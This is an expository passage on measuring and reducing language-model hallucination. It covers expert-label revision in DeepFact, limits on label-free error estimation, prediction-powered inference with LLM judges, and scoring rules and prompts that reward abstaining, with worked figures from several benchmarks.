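All these benchmarks rely on human judgment at some point, but people also find long research reports hard to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check reports in their own fields. The researchers hid some claims whose correct labels they already knew among the others, and the experts labeled only 60.8% of these correctly. About four in five of the hidden claims were unsupported, so an expert who rejected everything would have scored about 80%. The experts probably accepted many claims they should have rejected.

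Huang and colleagues therefore made the labels open to revision. When an agent disagreed with a label, it had to submit its evidence. An expert compared the evidence with the reasons for the existing label and changed the label if the agent's case was stronger. The researchers scored the agent only after this review. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%.

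The experts did not simply defer to the agents. The breakdown below matches the first round of revisions, in which accuracy rose to about 80%.

| What happened | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|
| Expert and agent were both right | 44.8% |
| Expert was wrong, and a correct agent changed the expert's mind | 22.4% |
| Expert was right and rejected the agent's wrong verdict | 13.3% |
| Expert and agent were both wrong | 11.2% |
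| Expert stayed wrong although the agent was right | 5.6% |
| Expert was right, but a wrong agent changed the expert's mind | 2.8% |

By these figures, the agent alone was right on about 73% of the claims, so the expert and agent together did better than either alone. The result may not fully apply to natural errors, because the researchers created most of the hidden claims by inserting mistakes into real sentences.

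The final benchmark contains 944 claims and took more than 400 hours of expert work. Huang and colleagues' own checking agent scored 83.4% on it, compared with 55.9% for SAFE. Versions of that agent had proposed some of the revised labels, which may have given it an advantage. The procedure also examines only disagreements, so when an expert and an agent make the same mistake, the wrong label stays until a better agent disputes it.

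## Estimating an error rate with few labels or none

Proxies can rank answers by risk, but developers often want a number, such as the share of an agent's claims that are false. Without any labels, no proxy can supply that number unless the developer also assumes something about how errors behave. The argument is short:

1. A label-free score depends only on what the models output.
2. Two possible worlds can contain the same outputs but different facts.
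3. The score is then the same in both worlds, although the error rates differ.
4. The score therefore cannot show which error rate is right, unless an assumption rules out one of the worlds.

Suppose a company announced that its new factory would open in 2017, and every website repeated this. Models trained on those websites would answer "2017" with the same confidence and agreement whether the factory opened on time or opened in 2018 without anyone writing about the delay. Their error rate on the question would be 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. The calculation with three models had the same problem, which only the assumption that models do better than chance could resolve.

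Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove a related result about how a model should answer, using the example question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and abstains if it doesn't. A model that sees only the question behaves the same way in both cases. To be honest at least 90% of the time in each case, it would have to both answer and abstain, each with a probability of at least 90%, which is impossible.

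### Replies to the argument

The second premise is the easiest to attack, because two worlds with different facts may be very unlikely to produce identical outputs, even if it is possible. Training data comes from the world, so if Yamamoto had published the study, other papers would probably cite it, and a model trained on them would respond differently. Mason and Anand's proof holds the model fixed while the world changes, so it leaves out this effect. The objection is strong for well-documented facts and weak for obscure ones. It also relies on an assumption about how closely text follows the facts, so anyone who raises it accepts the argument's conclusion.

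If one model says that a factory opened in 2017 and another says 2018, at least one of them is wrong. Such contradictions reveal only a minimum number of errors, since both models could be wrong. In 2017, Platanios and colleagues published a method that combines agreement between classifiers with logical constraints, such as categories that exclude each other. On four datasets, it estimated accuracy to within a few percent.

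Developers can also reject the first premise and use more than the models' outputs, such as their activations. Activations do not help in the factory example, because the same training data would produce the same network in both worlds. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) likewise argues that factual truth lies outside the model and that, in the worst case, no internal signal can certify it.

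Retrieved sources are more useful because their content can differ depending on whether the claim is true. How much a source helps depends on how likely it would be to contain the same information if the claim were false. Suppose the claim about 2017 is as likely to be true as false. A building inspector's record has a 95% chance of confirming the claim if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Finding that confirmation raises the probability of the claim to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. The company's press release gives 2017 in either case, so finding it leaves the probability at 50%.

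### Detecting hallucinations from correct examples

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) models hallucination detection as a game between a detector and an adversary. The game has a list of possible worlds, each a set of true statements. The adversary secretly chooses one as the real world and also chooses a language model, treated as the set of all statements it can produce. The adversary then shows the detector true statements one at a time, in any order, as long as every true statement eventually appears. After each one, the detector can ask whether the model produces particular statements, and then guesses whether everything the model produces is true. The detector succeeds if its guesses are always right from some point on.

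Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed only if true statements alone are enough to identify which world on a list of possible worlds is the real one. Earlier work in learning theory showed that this is impossible for most lists. For example, suppose a machine beeps, and it may stop after any number of beeps or never stop. The statements are that it beeps at least once, at least twice and so on. A model that produces all of these statements is right only if the machine never stops.

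After the detector has seen that the machine beeps at least 1,000 times, it cannot tell whether the machine will beep again. If it guesses that the model is truthful, the adversary repeats the old statements, as it would if the machine had stopped beeping, until the detector changes its guess. The adversary then shows new statements until the detector changes back, and so on, so the detector never settles on one guess.

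The paper's illustration does not work. Karbasi and colleagues say that detection is impossible when each world contains the multiples of one number, but a detector can calculate the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far, which eventually identifies the world. This mistake does not affect the theorem.

Detection becomes possible if the adversary must also show false statements, labeled as false. The detector can then call the model truthful until one of the model's statements is labeled false. If the machine stops after 1,000 beeps, the detector catches the model's error when it sees "at least 1,001 times" labeled as false. Karbasi and colleagues conclude that labeled errors are essential for detecting hallucinations. However, their proof assumes that the labels eventually cover every possible statement, which amounts to a complete answer key supplied one entry at a time. The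 detector also can't confirm at any point that a model is truthful, because a later label could still reveal an error.

The theorem concerns a single yes–no verdict on a whole model, and one false statement among infinitely many makes the model fail. Almost any real model would fail, so developers need to know how often it errs. The impossibility result does not rule out a detector that is right most of the time. The game also has no prompts, no mistakes in the data and no limits on computation. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications make detection easier, so real detection should be at least as hard. They leave open how many labeled errors a detector needs, what happens if some labels are wrong, and whether it could detect when the share of hallucinations exceeds a threshold. For a finite collection of claims, ordinary statistics can estimate that share from a random sample.

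### Correcting a judge with an audit sample

An LLM judge can check every claim cheaply, but the share it flags may be far from the true error rate. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on answers that a supplied source contradicted or did not support. GPT-6 Sol and a cheaper model, Perplexity Decider, both had a balanced accuracy of about 83%, which is the average of the share of bad answers caught and the share of good answers passed. But GPT-6 Sol missed 6% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 29% of the good ones, while Decider missed 32% and wrongly flagged 3%. If 10% of answers were bad, GPT-6 Sol would flag 35% of all answers and Decider about 10%. Decider's figure would be about right only because its two kinds of error roughly cancel at that error rate; if 30% of answers were bad, it would flag 23%.

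Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a small audit sample to correct such a judge:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all claims − (judge's rate in the audit − people's rate in the audit)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 claims. People then check another 200 claims, drawn at random from the same reports, and the judge checks these too.

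| | People find it false | People find it true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the claim | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Judge accepts the claim | 20 | 158 | 178 |
| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

The judge flagged 11% of the audited claims, but people found 18% of them false. The judge's rate is therefore 7 points too low, and the corrected rate is 12% + 7%, or 19%.

The standard error measures how much this estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another. If f is 1 for a flagged claim and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 for a false claim and 0 otherwise, it is

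√(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)

where n is the number of audited claims and N the number that only the judge checked. Here this is √(0.125/200 + 0.106/10,000), or 2.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 24%.

The audit alone gives an estimate of 18% with a standard error of √(0.148/200), or 2.7 points. To reduce that to 2.5 points without the judge, people would have to check 232 claims instead of 200. The judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore improve the estimate about as much as 32 extra labels, which would take people less than three hours at five minutes a claim. The improvement is small because people still have to measure how often the judge is wrong. They disagreed with the judge on 26 claims, not many fewer than the 36 they found to be false.

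With a worse judge, the corrected estimate can be less precise than the audit alone. If a judge flagged 12% of claims at random, the standard error would be 3.6 points, compared with 2.7 from the audit. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how well its verdicts match people's. A judge that flagged claims at random would get a weight near zero. For the judge in the example, the best weight is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 18.6% with a standard error of 2.4 points. Using the judge this way improves precision as much as adding about 65 labels to the audit would.

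To plan an audit, developers can also work backward from a target standard error to the number of labels they need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for this number and warns that treating a model's predictions as real labels leads to samples that are too small. For a standard error of 1 point in this example, people would need to check about 1,480 claims without the judge or 1,140 with it.

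All these calculations assume that the audited claims are a random sample. If people check only the claims they find suspicious, the correction will be wrong. The judge must also be independent of the audit labels. If a developer adjusts the judge's prompt until it does well on the 200 audited claims, the judge will look more accurate on those claims than on the other 10,000. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a way to use the same labels for both training and measuring errors. It splits the labels into groups and measures errors on each group using a model trained on the others.

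The standard error also leaves out the auditors' own mistakes. The two people who labeled answers for Valjakka and colleagues had strong agreement but still differed on nearly one answer in ten. If the auditors in the example had overlooked a quarter of the false claims, the sample would actually contain 48 instead of 36, and the corrected rate would be 25%, which is outside the confidence interval.

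### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of labels needed, so the small gain in the example is not due to a poor choice of formula.

The proof has two steps. The first limits what any unbiased method can gain by combining a random audit with a judge's yes–no verdicts. If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of ρ with people's, each label can be worth at most

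1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the judge. In the example, ρ² is 0.25, so the limit is 1.33. The 200 labels can be worth at most about 267, no matter how many more claims the judge checks.

The second step shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy. Each label is then worth at most two labels used without the judge. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes ten mistakes. The judge is most useful if it catches all ten wrong answers and mistakenly rejects ten right ones. Half of its rejections are then wrong, ρ² is 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8. This best-case value approaches two as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

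The example with 10,000 claims does not meet the condition for the second step, because the judge agrees with people on 87% of the audited claims and only 82% of those claims are true. The limit of 1.33 from the first step still applies. High agreement is therefore a poor guide to a judge's value. A judge that accepted every claim would agree with people on 82% of them but save no labels.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the limit for real models from 2024, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. The limit stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker LLaMA 2 7B.

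The theorem allows larger savings when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to eight. Checking whether a cited page supports a claim may be such a task, but checking an obscure fact from memory probably isn't. The theorem also assumes that people audit a simple random sample. Dividing the claims into groups and sampling each group separately can help, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests the judge rarely more than doubled the value of the labels within a group.

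Without an audit, a weaker judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes–no questions correctly, and its answers are used as the answer key. Models A and B both get those 80 right. Of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 10. Two wrong answers to a yes–no question always match, so A agrees with the judge on 95 questions and B on 90, which gives A the higher score even though B is more accurate.

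### Reusing an audit for another model

A developer who tests many models may want to use one audit for all of them. Simply adding 7 points to the judge's rate would not work, because the gap depends on how many claims are false. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

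error rate = (share flagged − w) / (c − w)

Here c is the share of false claims that the judge catches, and w is the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. In the audit, c is 16/36 (44%) and w is 6/164 (3.7%). If the judge flags 20% of a new model's claims, the formula gives an error rate of 40%, whereas adding 7 points would give 27%. The 40% estimate is right if c and w are the same for the new model.

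This flexibility makes the estimate less precise. For the original 10,000 claims, the formula gives 20.5% with a standard error of 5.1 points, nearly twice that of the audit alone.

Sharing one audit between models is also risky, because a judge may find one model's errors harder to detect than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. After correction with a shared audit, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction made the error much worse because c − w was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake. Separate audits with the *PPI++* correction put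 Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting c − w for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

A developer with no audit can still make explicit assumptions about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimation and constrains them. For example, if a judge catches between 40 and 60% of false claims, wrongly flags at most 5% of true ones and flags 12% of all claims, then between 13 and 30% of the claims must be false. That range may be too wide to be useful, and it is only as reliable as the assumed limits.

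### Claims that no auditor can check

Auditors may be unable to check some claims, such as an agent's explanation of a server failure after the operator has deleted the logs. Suppose auditors find 36 of 200 sampled claims false and 144 true, and cannot check the other 20. The error rate in the sample is 18% if all 20 are true and 28% if all are false. Leaving them out gives 36/180, or 20%, but this assumes they are false as often as the rest. They may be false more often, because the model probably had less evidence for them too. A larger audit would reduce the sampling error but would not narrow the range between 18% and 28%. The judge's verdicts don't help either, because nobody can measure how often the judge is wrong about these claims.

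Such claims are also a problem for training. Mason and Anand consider a supervisor who rewards a model's answers but has limited resources to check each one. If checking the answer about Yamamoto's study would take more than that, the supervisor gives it the same reward whether or not the study exists. They conclude that no training method based on these rewards can teach the model to answer if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't. Their conclusion is too strong, because the proof considers only the rewards for that answer. A model might learn from questions with easier-to-check answers to abstain whenever its search finds no study, and then do the same here. Whether it would is hard to test on claims nobody can check.

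Karpowicz proposes checking whether an agreed body of evidence implies what an answer claims. In one of his examples, a user asks about the outcome of negotiations between two countries, and the model knows only that they were discussing a trade agreement. Without knowing the outcome, a checker with the same evidence can reject "a comprehensive trade agreement reducing tariffs by 15%" and accept a reply that describes the talks and says the outcome is unknown. But supported claims can still be false, so evaluators should report the share of unsupported claims separately from the error rate.

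## Why guessing pays, and scoring rules that make abstaining pay

When a model has no information about how a trade negotiation ended, it can say so, but models often make up an outcome instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that learning to predict text makes some false statements almost unavoidable at first, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. The revised version in *Nature* adds an experiment with scoring rules that penalize wrong answers.

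Kalai and colleagues open the preprint by asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's date of birth and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

### Errors from learning to predict text

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word, leads to errors even if the training text contains none, as Kalai and colleagues prove. Their proof compares generating statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem is

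error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures a kind of miscalibration.

Suppose a model has learned nothing about a woman's birthday, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the cutoff is 1/364. Each date's probability is just below the cutoff, so the model rejects them all. It correctly rejects the wrong dates but also rejects the true one, which makes up half of the test, so its judging error rate is 50%. With δ at zero, the theorem gives a generation error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random date is wrong 99.7% of the time.

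The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of mistake in judging:

1. If the model accepts an error, it generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there.
2. Suppose the model rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training text, which is 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of what it generates must also fall below the cutoff. Valid statements can account for only a small part of that, at most |V|/|E|, so nearly all of it consists of errors.

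Step 2 relies on δ being small, where δ is the difference between how often the model generates statements above the cutoff and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to remove this difference, because wherever it exists, scaling the probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. A small δ means that the model generates these statements about as often as they occur in the training text, not that its stated confidence is calibrated.

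A model that always replies "I don't know" never makes an error, and this does not contradict the theorem. If the training text always gives the woman's birthday, δ is 1 for that model, and the bound drops below zero. The theorem applies to models that reproduce the frequencies of their training text. Later training can move a model away from those frequencies, so the theorem does not show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues say that a model that has learned not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated to its training text.

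### Facts that appear only once

A second theorem concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. For these facts, a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model can memorize a fact it saw only once. The errors come from facts it never saw, and the share of facts seen once estimates how often those will come up. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. When asked for a birthday it never saw, a pretrained model abstains only as often as its training text does, and otherwise it guesses.

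With N training examples and a share s of facts seen once, the full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, |E| is 364. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least 18.9% with a billion training examples, but only 7.7% with a million. The bound is close to the best possible. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a simple calibrated model whose error rate is at most slightly above s. The model memorizes every answer it has seen and, for all other questions, picks at random among the possible answers.

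The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If the training data mention Einstein's birthday 80 times and 20 other people's birthdays once each, s is 20%, even though 20 of the 21 people appear only once. A user who asked about random people would see a different error rate from one who asked mostly about Einstein. The theorem assumes that users ask each question as often as it appears in the training data, which Kalai and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

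Not all hallucinations fit this account. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, as the account predicts, since capitals appear often in text. But they have often invented academic references, even though most papers are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way of storing a list of titles. Miscounting the letters in a word has a similar cause, since models process tokens, not letters.

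### Why a guess never scores less

Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors. They then compare versions using benchmarks, most of which give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore scores higher on average even when p is 1%, and it never scores lower.

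OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show the effect on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On accuracy, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had seemed less knowledgeable only because it abstained.

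Kalai and colleagues also examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Only WildBench, which uses questions from real chats, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and very little. Under its instructions, a fair answer that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6 points out of 10 and one that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, so a grader might well score "I don't know" below a fair answer with hallucinations.

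### Objections to the incentive argument

Kalai and colleagues argue that some questions will always lack an answer that a model can find, such as birthdays that nobody has published, and that guessing on those questions will still raise a model's expected accuracy score. Better models do leave fewer questions to guess at. GPT-5 with web search already answers about 95% of SimpleQA correctly.

Some tests already penalize hallucination, but "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that one such test has little influence when most of the prominent ones reward guessing. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that answers every question falsely and gives each answer 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

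Kalai and colleagues show which behavior earns points on benchmarks, but they do not measure whether developers' choices follow the points. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the SimpleQA questions and o4-mini on 3%, although both come from OpenAI and were released under the same leaderboards. If leaderboards largely determined how often models guess, these rates should be similar. Developers can evidently make a model abstain when they want to. The incentive may still have a small effect, because a method that reduces errors but also lowers accuracy is harder to justify to a team competing on accuracy.

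### The confidence threshold

The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Kalai and colleagues trace the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)L

This is above 0 when p is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

which is the confidence threshold. The table shows four penalties and what a model would earn on average from an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

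| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score at p = 80% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | Abstain |

An equivalent rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. If t is 0.75, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which are the scores for a penalty of 3.

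Even a small penalty can change a ranking. GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini on SimpleQA once a wrong answer costs more than about 0.08 points.

Choosing the penalty is harder than calculating the threshold. A wrong expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, but a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity could lead to an injury. If the prompt doesn't include the scoring rule, the model has to estimate how much an error matters. If the penalty doesn't match the harm that errors cause, an overconfident or overcautious model can outscore one that abstains exactly when it should.

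### Stating the rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose including the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. They tell the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below t, and explain that abstaining earns a fraction t of the credit for a correct answer. When t is zero, they tell it to make its best guess. The same benchmark can then measure both a model's knowledge and whether it abstains when errors are heavily penalized.

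In February 2026 they tested whether a stated rule would reward developers for adopting a method that reduces hallucination. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, using a simple method related to semantic entropy. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer, and if not, it replied "I don't know". When the rule was never to abstain, the model instead picked the better of its two answers.

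Each cell below gives the average score per question without the filter and then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
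| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

As the first column of scores shows, a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the filter for GPT-5, because it lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, even though it reduced wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%. When the scoring rule was stated, the filter raised every model's score.

Much of this is due to the penalty. With a penalty of 1, the filter raised every score even when the prompt did not mention the rule. The gains under "no penalty, rule stated" come from a different procedure, choosing between two guesses, so they are weak evidence about a filter that abstains. But stating the rule improved the models' own decisions. GPT-5's score without the filter rose from 0.05 to 0.18 once the prompt gave the penalty.

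Kalai and colleagues also tested penalties of 3 and 9, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 75% and 90%. Without the filter, all four models had negative scores at both, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the prompt had told it to answer only if it was more than 75% confident. The models still answered far too often, although they abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, according to a caption in the paper.

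Few users write a threshold into their questions, so a model that scores well under a stated rule may not do as well in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues accept this and note that tests without a stated rule could usefully measure whether a model can tell by itself which errors would be serious. Their three outcomes also leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1998", which may be the most useful reply when the user can check it.

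### Do models follow the rule?

A stated rule can make a model abstain more even if the model doesn't apply the threshold, because the wording alone may make it cautious. Moon (2026) separated these two effects in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. In the main experiments, 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects. Some prompts contained only the rule by Kalai and colleagues. Others added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

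| Prompt | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, adding a prompt line that named the abstention reply raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it, whereas the rule requires abstention to rise. A reader who saw only the 91% could wrongly conclude that the models were following the rule carefully.

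At 93%, abstention had little room to rise. But in four other models that abstained on 38 to 66% of the questions, raising the threshold increased abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points. The models may also have assigned nearly all their answers a less than 50% chance of being right. If so, abstaining at every threshold was correct, but their estimates were far too low. Moon used graded answers to adjust P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. Answering whenever the adjusted figure exceeded 50% would have covered 46% of the questions, with 71% of the answers right. With the added line, the models answered only 7% of the questions.

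Whatever its confidence, a model that declines a question at one threshold should not answer it at a higher one. Without the added line, the models were inconsistent in this way on 13.5% of the questions on average, and one model was on 40%.

Moon then removed the need for self-assessment by giving each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the rule, and asking whether to answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. Poor self-knowledge therefore cannot be the only reason these models fail to follow the rule. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on this test, but the threshold still hardly affected whether they answered questions.

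These results apply to fairly small open models. The four frontier models in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more as the threshold rose. But in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models, including larger commercial ones, barely changed how often they abstained when the prompt gave the penalty but not the threshold. In their test, RiskEval, the prompt states that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses a given number and an abstention earns 0, so the model has to work out the threshold itself. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level science questions and school math.

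The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, which moves the threshold from 9% to 99%. Abstention rates and the models' stated confidence barely changed. An extra instruction to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain had a negligible effect.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved all ten models' scores. They divided each score by 1 + L to make scores comparable across penalties. On that scale, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17.

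They conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't use it. The scores only partly support this, because all ten models still scored below zero after the correction, and always abstaining would have scored higher. Stated confidence on this exam was also far too high for a threshold to work well. It differed from actual accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

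Moon found a similar limit when applying a threshold to P(True) outside the model. The method worked well at a 50% threshold when the graded answers used to adjust P(True) came from the same questions. When the adjustment was based on TriviaQA, the method scored worse on PopQA at a 75% threshold than always abstaining. Training a model to follow thresholds had mixed results, and one model often failed at thresholds not included in its training.

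### Rewarding abstention

A prompt can also offer points for abstaining. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined three elements in one prompt: a request for the model's confidence, a scoring rule, and five principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main tests, a correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention scored 0.4. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) is greater than 0.4, so the threshold is 70%.

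On PopQA, GPT-5 mini with a plain prompt answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were false. With I-CALM, it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were false. Zong and colleagues then made it guess on the questions it had skipped, to check whether it was abstaining on the right ones. Abstaining had prevented 64% of the wrong answers it would otherwise have given and 19% of the right ones.

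Without the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were false. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25%, because it also withheld many correct answers. The reward for abstaining affected its decisions about whether to answer far more than the penalty for errors or the reward for correct answers did. Yet raising the penalty from 1 to 100 moves the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to above 99%, so a model that maximized its expected score would answer almost nothing at the higher penalty.

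I-CALM does less well by its own payoffs. GPT-5 mini's average score works out at about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.4 it would earn by always abstaining. Asking the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain would have earned about 0.45, because it then answered only 29% of the questions and got 78% of those right. Zong and colleagues use the payoffs to steer the model, not to grade it, and they regard such a low rate of answering as a drawback. The plain instruction was also unpredictable, and made Meta's Llama-3-8B abstain on 99.8% of the questions.

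### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis that builds a penalty into its main score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without web search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it gives no numerical threshold. Another language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in these four groups, then

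net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A program that never answered would score 0, which in November 2025 would have put it in fourth place among the 36 models tested. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

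Scores are now much higher, even though in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so about 12% of its replies were wrong. The other 9% were partially correct or abstentions. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among replies that weren't fully correct, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, although rounding in the published figures means it could be from 51% to 63%.

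The 57% is the share of wrong answers among the replies that were not correct, so it leaves out the 79% that the model got right. Of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, only about 13% were wrong. The table compares Fable 5.2 with an imaginary small model that abstains on nearly everything.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Imaginary small model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 5% |
| Wrong | 12% | 8% |
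| Partially correct or abstained | 9% | 87% |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 8% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 13% | 62% |
| Net score | 67 | −3 |

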